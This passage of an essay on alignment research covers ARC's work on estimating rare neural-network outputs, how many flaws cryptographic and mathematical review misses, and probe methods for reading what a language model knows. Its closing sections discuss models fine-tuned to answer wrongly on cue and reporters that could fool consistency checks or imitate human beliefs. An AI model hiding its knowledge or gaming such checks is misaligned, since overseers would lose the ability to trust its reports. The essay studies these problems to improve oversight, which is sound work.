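The starting point was an old belief among mathematicians that when something happens that looks wildly unlikely, there is a reason. Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. Nobody can refute it in this form. Matolcsi recalled that ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason why the Hadamard conjecture, a claim about square grids of +1s and −1s that most mathematicians believe, should be true. They found none, so they supposed that either the conjecture is false or there is a reason nobody has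 discovered. They could say the same about any other apparent exception.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is more exact because it concerns circuits. A reversible circuit rearranges its possible inputs without merging any of them. With four bits there are 16 inputs and about 21 trillion ways to rearrange them. If a randomly built circuit acts like a random rearrangement, the chance that it leaves every input unchanged is about 1 in 21 trillion. Anyone who finds such a circuit will suspect a reason, for instance that its second half undoes its first. The conjecture is roughly that whenever a circuit has a suitable kind of unlikely property, there is a short explanation that a fast algorithm can check. The conjecture gave researchers outside ARC something to work on, and Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took up the case of random neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline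 for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*.

The second claim is the *matching sampling principle*. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. According to the principle, an algorithm that reasons from the network's structure can do at least as well with the same amount of computation. ARC states it for a network with parameters θ that takes a question *c* and a random input *x*. For every θ there should be an explanation, not much longer than θ, that lets the algorithm meet this condition:

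average over *c* of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of the variance of the output.

The algorithm may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and the right-hand side is the error that sampling would have after that many runs.

ARC added the question *c* to close a loophole in the first version. The explanation could have contained the network's average output, and the algorithm could have copied it. In the revised version, the algorithm has to answer a question chosen at random from a great many, and a short explanation can't contain all the answers. ARC found and fixed this flaw on paper, as a builder and breaker would.

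*Competing with sampling* suggests an example small enough to work through. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Its output depends only on the first 10 bits, which have 1,024 possible patterns, and it outputs 1 for 502 of them (49.0%). The explanation is that only those 10 bits matter.

Suppose there is time for 512 runs. The algorithm tries 512 different patterns and gets, say, 245 ones. There is no evidence about the other 512, so it assumes half of them give a 1. Its estimate is (245 + 256)/1,024, or 48.9%. Sampling draws random 100-bit inputs, some of which repeat a pattern it has already tried, and assumes the untried patterns resemble the tried ones. If the circuit's 1,024 outputs look like coin tosses, the typical errors are as follows.

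| Runs | Sampling | Reasoning from the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,024 | 1.6 points | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0 |

Without the explanation, the algorithm could check only a tiny share of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs and would keep answering 50%, about one percentage point too high. After 10,000 runs, sampling would usually give a closer estimate. ARC's principle would fail in this way if someone found a circuit with an average that sampling can measure but no short explanation can account for.

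The gain can be much larger for rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate that probability with about 3 million runs by estimating each condition separately, while sampling for the catastrophe directly would need around 10¹⁸ runs.

One part of the principle is still vague, because ARC requires the algorithm to be *mechanistic* but has no formal definition of the word. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* offers a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. People may disagree about whether an algorithm follows this rule, but they can measure whether it outperforms sampling.

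The principle requires only that an explanation exists, but developers would also have to find it. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. A breaker can therefore propose a network whose weights are scrambled this way. In response, ARC proposes to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. ARC hopes that finding the explanation will take no more computation than training the network, so doing both would take roughly twice as much as training alone.

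### What the measurements showed

ARC's first experiment of this kind came before the matching sampling principle. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a small language model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when given random text. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of text. For each combination they chose 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion runs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so simple sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

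Two of their methods use *importance sampling*. They search for inputs that make the rare token more likely, then correct for having chosen those inputs on purpose. A third, inspired by heuristic arguments, splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The fourth, which Wu and Hilton regarded as a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score.

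The two importance sampling methods did best. The method inspired by heuristic arguments came third. The bell curve method was barely better than always giving the same well-chosen number, which is about as well as simple sampling could do. Wu and Hilton had developed the methods on four of the eight kinds of text and saved the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

When a commenter offered this paper as evidence in ARC's favour, Matolcsi answered that it reported a negative result, because the method based on ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline, though he added that these were only first experiments. He is right that the method lost to importance sampling, which uses no heuristic argument. But "baseline" is misleading here, because the method beat simple sampling and the method that the paper calls a baseline. It also got its information about the model's internal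 state from random samples, which ARC's later rule of thumb would not allow. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ARC now wants to build.

Wu and Hilton still preferred the losing approach for the long run, and gave a counterexample to importance sampling, which had won. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling fails. But the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. This example supports their preference only if dangerous behaviour in real models is about as hard to find as the input to a hash, which the experiment did not test.

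Others have since worked on the same task. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a new way to score the estimates and a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a chain of three steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, has a 1 in a billion chance overall. Wu and Hilton had pointed out that an earlier method of this type, for image models, still had to find inputs that produced the rare output. Progress on such methods helps developers but doesn't test whether reasoning from structure works.

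ARC got a much better result for random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple networks made of fully connected layers. Its algorithm never runs the network on an input. It starts with a summary of the input distribution, calculates how the first layer changes that summary, and continues layer by layer. The simplest summary contains only averages, the next adds correlations between pairs of neurons, and later ones add relationships among three or four neurons.

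They proved that for a fixed number of layers and a wide enough network, the algorithm is faster than sampling at the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks whose activation function (the rule each neuron applies to its input) is a polynomial. In their experiments, they used the more common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and checked the algorithm's estimates against about 17 billion samples. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked relationships among four neurons did worse than sampling.

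The algorithm also did well on rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, while a similar amount of computation was enough for only 5,695 sampling runs.

ARC had described the general algorithm in an appendix in 2022, but several details are new, and without two of them the error stops shrinking as the network gets wider. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the new details entirely to the decision to try to outperform sampling. That is ARC's own account, but it fits the timing, since the idea had been available for years and improved once the researchers had that goal.

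However, a random network has no learned structure to explain. These results test the estimating half of the plan but barely test the harder half, finding explanations for trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their algorithm to train a small network to copy a random one, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspected this was because the algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks. ARC has also made partial progress on networks with one trained layer. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

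In 2026 ARC opened the estimation problem to outsiders by running the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition platform AIcrowd. The later rounds had at least $100,000 in prizes. In ARC and AIcrowd's *WhestBench 2026* (2026), entrants get the weights of a random network and a fixed amount of computation, and must predict the average output of every neuron. AIcrowd told entrants that ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper. A program compares each prediction with a measured answer, whereas judges in the 2022 contest had to decide whether a proposal needed a new counterexample.

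The score doesn't measure everything ARC wants to know. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the entrant skye_nygaard (2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than the reference figure for random sampling. The entry uses the same carefully spaced set of inputs for every network, so it gets its advantage without examining any particular network's structure. This is a legitimate way to score well, but it brings ARC no closer to explaining what a network has learned.

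### Christiano's bet in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan for that case, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use it to answer questions that sampling can't.

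His estimate depends on two claims. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He thinks it less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself. Including some smaller benefits, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

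These numbers are no more rigorous than the ones he gave in 2021, but he now expects to find out sooner whether the plan works. He calls it a "specific and falsifiable" technical bet and thinks there is a significant chance that, if it fails, ARC will know within 6–12 months. In 2021 he hoped for major progress within a year, but nobody could have said exactly what result would show that the approach had failed.

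*Returning to ARC* doesn't name a network or a score that would settle the bet. Christiano came closer in his 2026 reply to Matolcsi, using the example of a chess-playing model. He wrote that ARC's methods should be able to predict how much less likely the model is to win against a given opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than playing out a batch of games would. Anyone could check such a prediction by letting the model play. He also wrote that ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational setting such as chess, so it can no longer excuse a failure there by saying that some facts have no explanation, as it could have in 2025.

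## What cryptography and mathematics show about undetected errors

Christiano may soon learn whether ARC's bet has failed, but nobody can say how many flaws the earlier rounds on paper missed. Most of those schemes were never built, and few people kept attacking them once interest moved elsewhere. Cryptographers and mathematicians have worked with proposals, attacks and proofs for much longer, and their publications record when someone made a claim and when someone else refuted it. These records cover what a whole field finds over many years, whereas the medical journals' planted errors measured what one reviewer finds in one reading.

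### The NIST competition

In 2017 NIST, the US standards institute, published 69 proposed encryption and signature schemes meant to resist attack by quantum computers. That year's submissions came from 278 people (Regenscheid, 2025, *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes*). Anyone could attack the schemes, and the entrants had good reason to attack each other's.

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, checked what had happened to all 69 by November 2023. He counted a scheme as broken if attacking its smallest version was known to be easier than finding a key for AES-128, a standard cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys. If it was unclear how much computation an attack needed, he counted the scheme as unbroken. Bernstein had entered schemes himself and has a long-running dispute with NIST, but he names the attack behind each verdict,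 so others can check his count.

| Group | Schemes | Known to be broken |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Of those 48, passed over by NIST | 20 | 2 (10%) |

The first round ended in January 2019, after a little over a year of public attack. It caught 21 of the 33 schemes now known to be flawed and let the other 12 through, a miss rate of 36% that rises with every later break.

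Among the 21, attackers could forge a WalnutDSA signature in under a second and recover Edon-K's secret in less than a minute. But several of the 12 that survived the round turned out to be just as weak. An attacker could read BIG QUAKE messages about as fast as the intended recipient, and a standard laptop could break the signature scheme Rainbow in 53 hours on average.

The schemes NIST chose were broken more often than the ones it passed over. Bernstein calculates that someone picking 28 of the 48 at random would have had less than a 1% chance of a result this bad. That calculation treats the breaks as independent, but four of the ten broken choices used the same kind of mathematics and were broken together.

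He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes over secure ones. Another possibility is that attackers concentrated on the schemes NIST had chosen. In that case, the 20 others may contain more undiscovered flaws, and their low failure rate is partly due to less scrutiny.

### SIKE

One of the 12, SIKE, was based on SIDH, a method David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. SIDH uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points that can be added together, and isogenies, which are maps between curves that preserve this addition. Each user keeps an isogeny secret and publishes the curve it leads to. Working out the isogeny from the curves alone seems very hard, even for a quantum computer. But for two users to arrive at the same key, each also has to publish where the secret map sends certain points.

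Researchers already knew that these extra points could be dangerous. In a talk on their own attack, Castryck and Decru (2023) listed two earlier attacks, one on versions of SIDH with unbalanced parameters and one on users who kept the same key for a long time. Neither attack broke SIKE as submitted, and NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July 2022.

Twenty-five days later, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, used the extra points to recover the secret. They relied on a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, 14 years before SIDH existed. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that Castryck and Decru's code solved a $50,000 Microsoft challenge in under five minutes on a single processor core. The code broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in less than an hour and the largest in about 20 hours. Decru and Sabrina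 Kunzweiler later cut the time for the largest to 11 seconds.

Specialists had a prize to win, a precise target and 11 years, and they still missed an attack that runs on an ordinary computer. Finding it required connecting two areas of mathematics. The attacks on special cases were a warning, but they were easy to dismiss because each depended on a condition that SIKE didn't meet. A builder who answers an objection by pointing out that it applies only to a special case should probably keep the objection on the list.

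### A weakness that an AI system found

Bernstein's count stops in 2023, and the tools for finding flaws have changed since then. NIST later held another contest for signature schemes, which received 50 submissions. In May 2026, NIST (2026) advanced nine of them to the third round, including HAWK, which relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a faster attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Researchers had already proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but they hadn't settled whether anyone could find one efficiently. One of the model's agents rejected the idea as infeasible before a second agent found an efficient way to do it.

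The attack lowered the expected number of steps needed to break a version called HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is a practice target for attackers and not one of the two sizes proposed for use (The Hacker News, 2026). The proposed sizes remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the security their designers claimed.

This is a company's account of its own product, but outsiders could check the result. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours of the public announcement, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 12 hours after that. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted a separate claim in HAWK's specification, about protection against people who register deceptive public keys. Two rounds of expert review had missed both problems.

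### Needham–Schroeder

The Needham–Schroeder protocol and OCB2 are famous partly because their flaws went unnoticed for so long, so we can't use them to estimate how common such flaws are. They are more useful for understanding how a flaw can go unnoticed when many people have read the design.

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a way for two people on a network to confirm each other's identity. Leaving out how they get each other's public keys, it has three messages:

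1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them.
2. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Each has now returned a number that only the right person could have read, which seems to prove that both are who they claim to be. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, found a way around this for a dishonest user, here called Charlie:

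1. Alice starts an ordinary session with Charlie and sends him her name and number.
2. Charlie decrypts them, encrypts them again for Bob, and pretends to be Alice.
3. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Charlie can't read this message, so he forwards it to her.
4. Alice recognises her own number and assumes that the reply came from Charlie. She decrypts Bob's number and sends it to Charlie.
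5. Charlie sends it to Bob, who now believes that he is talking to Alice.

If Bob is a bank, Charlie can ask him to transfer money out of Alice's account. Putting Bob's name in the second message fixes this, because Alice would then see that the reply hadn't come from Charlie.

The attack needs no advanced mathematics, yet it took 17 years to find. In the meantime, someone had published an incorrect proof that the protocol worked. Lowe's second paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, showed that a model checker, a program that goes through every possible sequence of events in a small system, could find the attack automatically. The model checker found no attack on the repaired protocol with one Alice and one Bob. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would give an attack on this small one.

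Needham and Schroeder may not have made a mistake. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, recalls that Needham was "jolly annoyed" by the attack. The 1978 paper was written for people who wanted to communicate securely, and it assumed an intruder who could read, alter and replay messages but was not a user of the system. Under those assumptions, Alice would never start a session with Charlie, the intruder. Five years later, other researchers proposed a stronger intruder who also has an account, which became the usual assumption. Almost nobody seems to have gone back to check what the 1978 paper assumed.

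Paulson had a similar problem with one of his own proofs, which verified a protocol that could authenticate any number of people at once. The designers had avoided ordinary encryption because of American export rules and had combined messages with random-looking data instead. Paulson couldn't reason about that operation and thought it rather silly, so he verified a version with ordinary encryption. His proof of that version was correct, but in the designers' version one dishonest participant could obtain every key handed out in that run.

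### OCB2

OCB2 is an encryption method that adds a tag meant to reveal any change to the message. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof of its security, and it became part of an international standard in 2009.

On 30 October 2018, Inoue and Minematsu posted *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, which describes a way to forge messages that OCB2 would accept. They had tested the attack against the reference code. Other researchers extended it that autumn. The combined paper, also called *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), describes practical ways to forge any message and to recover whole messages without the key.

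OCB2 is built from a component called XEX*, which has two forms. One combines the data with a secret mask before encrypting it, and the other does so before and after. The security theorem for XEX* holds only if nobody uses both forms with the same mask. OCB2 switches forms for the last block of a message. An attacker can make the system use both forms with the same mask by having one message encrypted and then submitting a shorter forgery.

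The theorem about XEX* was correct, but the proof of OCB2 applied it to a case that didn't meet one of its conditions. Readers missed this for 14 years, including nine after OCB2 became a standard. A proof assistant would probably have caught the error.

### Attacks that were wrong

Cryptographers also raise false alarms. Paulson thinks that researchers who look for attacks have an incentive to publish impossible ones, because their field rewards new attacks. He once heard a student present an "attack" that put random data where a message should contain the time. The data would have had the wrong length, and the recipient would have rejected it anyway. The attack was nevertheless in a database that researchers used to test their verification tools.

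When the stakes are high, experts find such mistakes quickly. Keyfactor's *Mathematics* (2026), a security company's post, describes a paper of 31 July 2026 in which Daniel Simon claimed that a quantum computer could efficiently solve a lattice-related problem. If he had been right, several new NIST standards would have been in danger. About two weeks later, three other researchers published a machine-checked proof that his argument could not work. Earlier claims against lattices and RSA, an older encryption scheme, were also discredited within weeks.

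False claims of attacks on major schemes therefore seem to last for weeks, while real flaws can go unnoticed for years. When someone claims to have broken a standard, experts know exactly what to check and have an urgent reason to check it. They don't know where to look for a flaw that no one has reported.

### Errors in published mathematics

A miss rate is harder to calculate for mathematics because papers appear one at a time, nobody holds a contest to refute them, and a theorem that nobody uses may never get a second careful reading. But some mathematicians have described their own errors in detail.

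Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in a 2014 essay. The first was in a paper he wrote in the early 1990s. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and built on it without noticing that an important lemma was false. Voevodsky found the mistake around 1999, while he was lecturing on the material and a colleague, Pierre Deligne, was checking every step. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

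The second error lasted longer because Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov rejected the counterexample. Around 1990 they published a theorem that a certain kind of algebraic structure can describe every shape, if shapes that can be continuously deformed into each other count as the same. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that these structures can't properly describe even an ordinary sphere. But he did not identify a faulty step in the proof, and Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply.

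Voevodsky remained sure that he and his coauthor were right until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's paper. Other mathematicians had doubted the theorem enough to stop using it, but nobody confronted the two, who both had strong reputations. Wentworth and Lorell had also explained away evidence against their resampling theorem, but they could settle the matter with a calculation. Partly because of his experiences, Voevodsky spent his later years promoting proof assistants.

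Mathematicians who formalise published proofs find mistakes, though often ones they can repair. Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in Vladimir Shchur's 2013 proof about a type of curved space when he tried to verify it in the proof assistant Isabelle. The two published a repair in 2019, and the theorem turned out to be true. In 2023 Terence Tao was formalising one of his own papers in Lean, another proof assistant, when he noticed that a formula divided by zero in one small case. He fixed the error easily. Sometimes formalisation only confirms the result. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem he still had slight doubts about, and by July 2022 a group of volunteers had verified it in Lean.

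These cases suggest that a published theorem is more likely to be true than its proof is to be error-free. They don't provide an error rate, because people tend to formalise important theorems that others have already read closely.

### What carries over to alignment

The invented example of 200 alignment proposals assumed a 10% miss rate. If the rate were 36%, the NIST figure, about 69 of the 190 flawed proposals would pass, along with the same 8 sound ones. About 90% of the proposals that passed would then be flawed, instead of 70%.

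Alignment's real miss rate is probably higher than 36%. One reason is that NIST gave attackers numerical targets, whereas a breaker in alignment usually has to persuade people that the model knew better or that a shortcut took little enough computation. Some flaws will survive because the critic can't state them precisely, or because the builder can change the proposal slightly each time, as happened in Matolcsi's discussions at ARC.

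Cryptographers can also run many of their attacks. Of the 33 breaks that Bernstein lists, he treats 20 as demonstrated and estimates the computation needed for the other 13. People accept an attack much more quickly when it can be run. Anthropic found its attack on HAWK much easier to verify because the code could recover a key from start to finish. In the same project, the model took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, but that attack needs far too much computation to run. Two researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Most failure stories can't be run either, though Armstrong's corridor and the counterexample to the resampling theorem are exceptions.

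Far more people look for flaws in cryptography than in alignment theory, and many are paid to do it. By Keyfactor's count, researchers posted 325 works on attacking cryptographic schemes to one archive in 2025, and 2026 was on course for nearly 400. Cryptographers can build a career on breaking competitors' schemes. In alignment, the SmartVault contest paid mainly for new schemes and left its organisers to find most of the counterexamples. An alignment proposal may therefore have no known counterexample only because nobody has spent much time looking. The same may be true of the 20 schemes NIST passed over.

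Other differences could raise or lower the rate. Finding the flaw in SIKE required a theorem from another part of mathematics, whereas the simplest SmartVault proposals failed as soon as someone described the human simulator. If most alignment proposals have such basic flaws, breakers may catch a larger share of flaws than cryptographers do. But people may have found only the basic flaws so far.

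Cryptography and alignment theory also set different standards for a successful attack. To break a NIST scheme, an attacker had to succeed with less computation than a stated amount. Under the worst-case standard, an alignment breaker has to show much less. This should reduce missed errors and increase false alarms, but nobody has measured either effect. Cryptography doesn't provide a false-alarm rate for comparison either, because Bernstein counted schemes that attackers broke, not sound schemes that people wrongly rejected.

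Alignment researchers could collect some of the missing data. Bernstein could calculate a failure rate because NIST had fixed its list of schemes in 2017, before anyone knew which would be broken. The 197 contest entries from 2022 could serve as a similar list. Someone would need to record which entries the judges thought they had broken, and how, and then add the date of every later counterexample or successful defence.

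## Comparing paper checks with experiments

Until someone collects data like that, nobody knows how much a search on paper is worth. Invented numbers can still show what its value depends on. Suppose that five critics read a proposal independently, and each has a 25% chance of noticing a particular flaw, which is roughly how often medical reviewers found planted errors. The chance that at least one of them notices it is

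1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%.

Now suppose that 30% of flaws depend on an idea none of the critics has had, so none of them can find those flaws. If they find the other flaws as often as before, five critics together find 0.7 × 76%, or about 53%, of all flaws.

| Critics | Flaws found if all are visible | Flaws found if 30% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 18% |
| 5 | 76% | 53% |
| 10 | 94% | 66% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 70% |

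In the last column, doubling the number of critics from 10 to 20 adds only four percentage points, and adding more can never raise the figure above 70%. To find the rest, researchers need a check that doesn't depend on the same people having the right idea.

The same kind of arithmetic gives the chance that a surviving proposal is sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and all of them survive the search along with 20% of the 950 flawed ones. That leaves 50 sound proposals and 190 flawed ones, so a survivor has a 21% chance of being sound.

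If the same critics search again and find only 10% of the remaining flaws, the chance that a surviving proposal is sound rises to 23%. Suppose the researchers run an experiment instead. It can't detect half of the remaining flaws, because they would appear only in more capable systems, but it catches 80% of the others. That leaves 114 flawed proposals, and a surviving proposal has a 30% chance of being sound. The experiment helps more in this example because the critics have already found most of the flaws they are able to find.

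### Reading a model's knowledge without labels

Researchers have used both paper checks and experiments to study whether people can read what a model knows from its internal state. The reporter in the SmartVault was meant to do this for a very capable predictor. Experimenters have tried a simpler version on language models using *probes*, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations.

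In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model knows without using labels or the model's own answers. They turned each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for each. A probe then used these activations to give each statement a probability of being true. To stop the probe from detecting only whether a statement ended in "Yes" or "No", they first subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and did the same for "No".

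Let *p*₊ be the probability for the "Yes" statement and *p*₋ the probability for the "No" statement. Training minimizes the average of

[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. Burns and colleagues called this method *contrast-consistent search*. They argued that truth satisfies these conditions and that few other features inside a language model are likely to do so.

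They tested it on six models and ten datasets, which covered tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering common-sense questions. The averages below leave out one model because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model, after correcting its bias towards one answer | 67.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% |
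| Probe trained on correct labels | 83.7% |

The method closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between asking the model and training a probe on correct labels. Rewording the prompt also changed its accuracy about half as much as it changed the accuracy of the model's answers. However, the probe separates the statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues treated as true whichever group gave the higher accuracy, although they described a way to choose without labels.

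To see whether the probe could find knowledge that a model doesn't express, the researchers began the prompt with several questions followed by wrong answers. This hardly affected most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This result could mean that UnifiedQA's answers didn't reflect its internal knowledge, or that the unusual prompt simply confused it. The researchers noticed that a series of *correctly* answered questions affected the models in much the same way, which fits the second explanation. They had no test in which a model was actively lying, and suggested building one.

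### A short proof and a random word

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, attacked the method with both a proof and experiments. Their first theorem takes only a line to prove. Choose any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with *p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h* scores

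[*h* − *h*]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0,

which is the best possible score. So the score can't distinguish a probe that has found the truth from one that counts letters. Their second theorem covers probes with imperfect scores. It shows, for a slightly corrected version of the formula, that any probe can be changed into one that gives arbitrary answers without changing its score.

The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A simple linear probe may be unable to count letters, and even if it could, training might first find a probe that tracks the truth. Researchers had to run the method to see which probe it would find.

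Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The accuracy of probes trained without labels fell to 50% on the reviews, no better than guessing. Two methods simpler than contrast-consistent search learned to detect which word had been added. With contrast-consistent search, the result depended on the probe's random starting values, and many of the 50 starts gave a probe that distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

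In a more realistic experiment, each prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods still mostly gave the right answer.

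A fourth experiment compared three reasonable ways of asking about common misconceptions, without adding anything artificial. The probes' accuracy varied with the wording. The researchers found no principled reason to prefer one wording, since someone without labels can't check which works best.

A probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. The methods without labels instead picked up whatever was most prominent. Nobody would have correct labels for information that a system has and people don't.

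### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to make 96 models that would give wrong answers in known circumstances. Each model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt, but makes a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, the mistake is to make the first digit of the answer one too high, so with Bob in the prompt the model accepts 23 + 14 = 47 and rejects 23 + 14 = 37.

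In the main tests, the researchers trained the probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer is also the correct one. A probe could therefore learn to detect either. Testing it on Bob's prompts shows which it learned. This is much like the test case with the direct translator and the human simulator.

They measured each probe by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one (the AUROC), so guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

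(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe that has learned Bob's mistakes, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. If the floor were 0.5 and the ceiling 0.9, a probe that scored 0.8 would recover 75% of the gap between them.

Like contrast-consistent search, the best method used pairs of statements, but it was trained on labels. It recovered 89% of the gap on Bob's prompts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those used in training. An anomaly detector given no labelled examples also recognised when a model was answering untruthfully, with a score of 0.95.

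These results are encouraging for the plan to label only easy cases, but the test was easier than the SmartVault in some important ways. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, and in most of the experiments the researchers trained them in while changing the models as little as possible. The models may therefore have kept much of what they originally represented as true. Training also did not reward the models for hiding anything from a probe.

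### Which failures the counterexamples had predicted

The 2021 counterexamples already included the central problem, that a good and a bad method of reading a model's knowledge can get exactly the same score in training. Christiano and colleagues also discussed consistency checks. They suspected that a bad reporter could always find some way to look consistent under whatever checks people could apply, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. The theorems about contrast-consistent search prove a simple case of this. In the 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center found similar gaps in proposals that combined consistency checks with other ideas.

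The probes that predicted Alice's opinion resemble the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. But Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that a probe could get the same result without representing anyone's beliefs, by detecting whether two words in the prompt matched. Their prompts contained "positive" or "negative" once as Alice's opinion and once as the proposed answer. The experiment about companies is better evidence for the prediction because its prompts never state Alice's opinion of the text in question.

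In the 2021 counterexamples, the bad reporter imitates a person or carefully searches for a convincing answer. None of them is as crude as the random words. Christiano and colleagues had dismissed a reporter that answers "banana" in one particular year. Their reporters were trained on labels, which would also have ruled out a probe that only distinguishes "Banana" from "Shed". Someone who removes the labels from a proposal should reconsider the silly counterexamples as well as the clever ones.

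The counterexamples also didn't predict how much the results would depend on a probe's starting values or the wording of a prompt. A breaker could have named these as possible problems, but only an experiment could show how large they were.

The good results with the quirky models don't refute the counterexamples, which were never meant to predict how often a simple method works. But the results do make it less likely that ordinary training produces a human simulator in models of that size. Christiano and colleagues had acknowledged that some people expected the simple method to work in practice, even for very intelligent systems.

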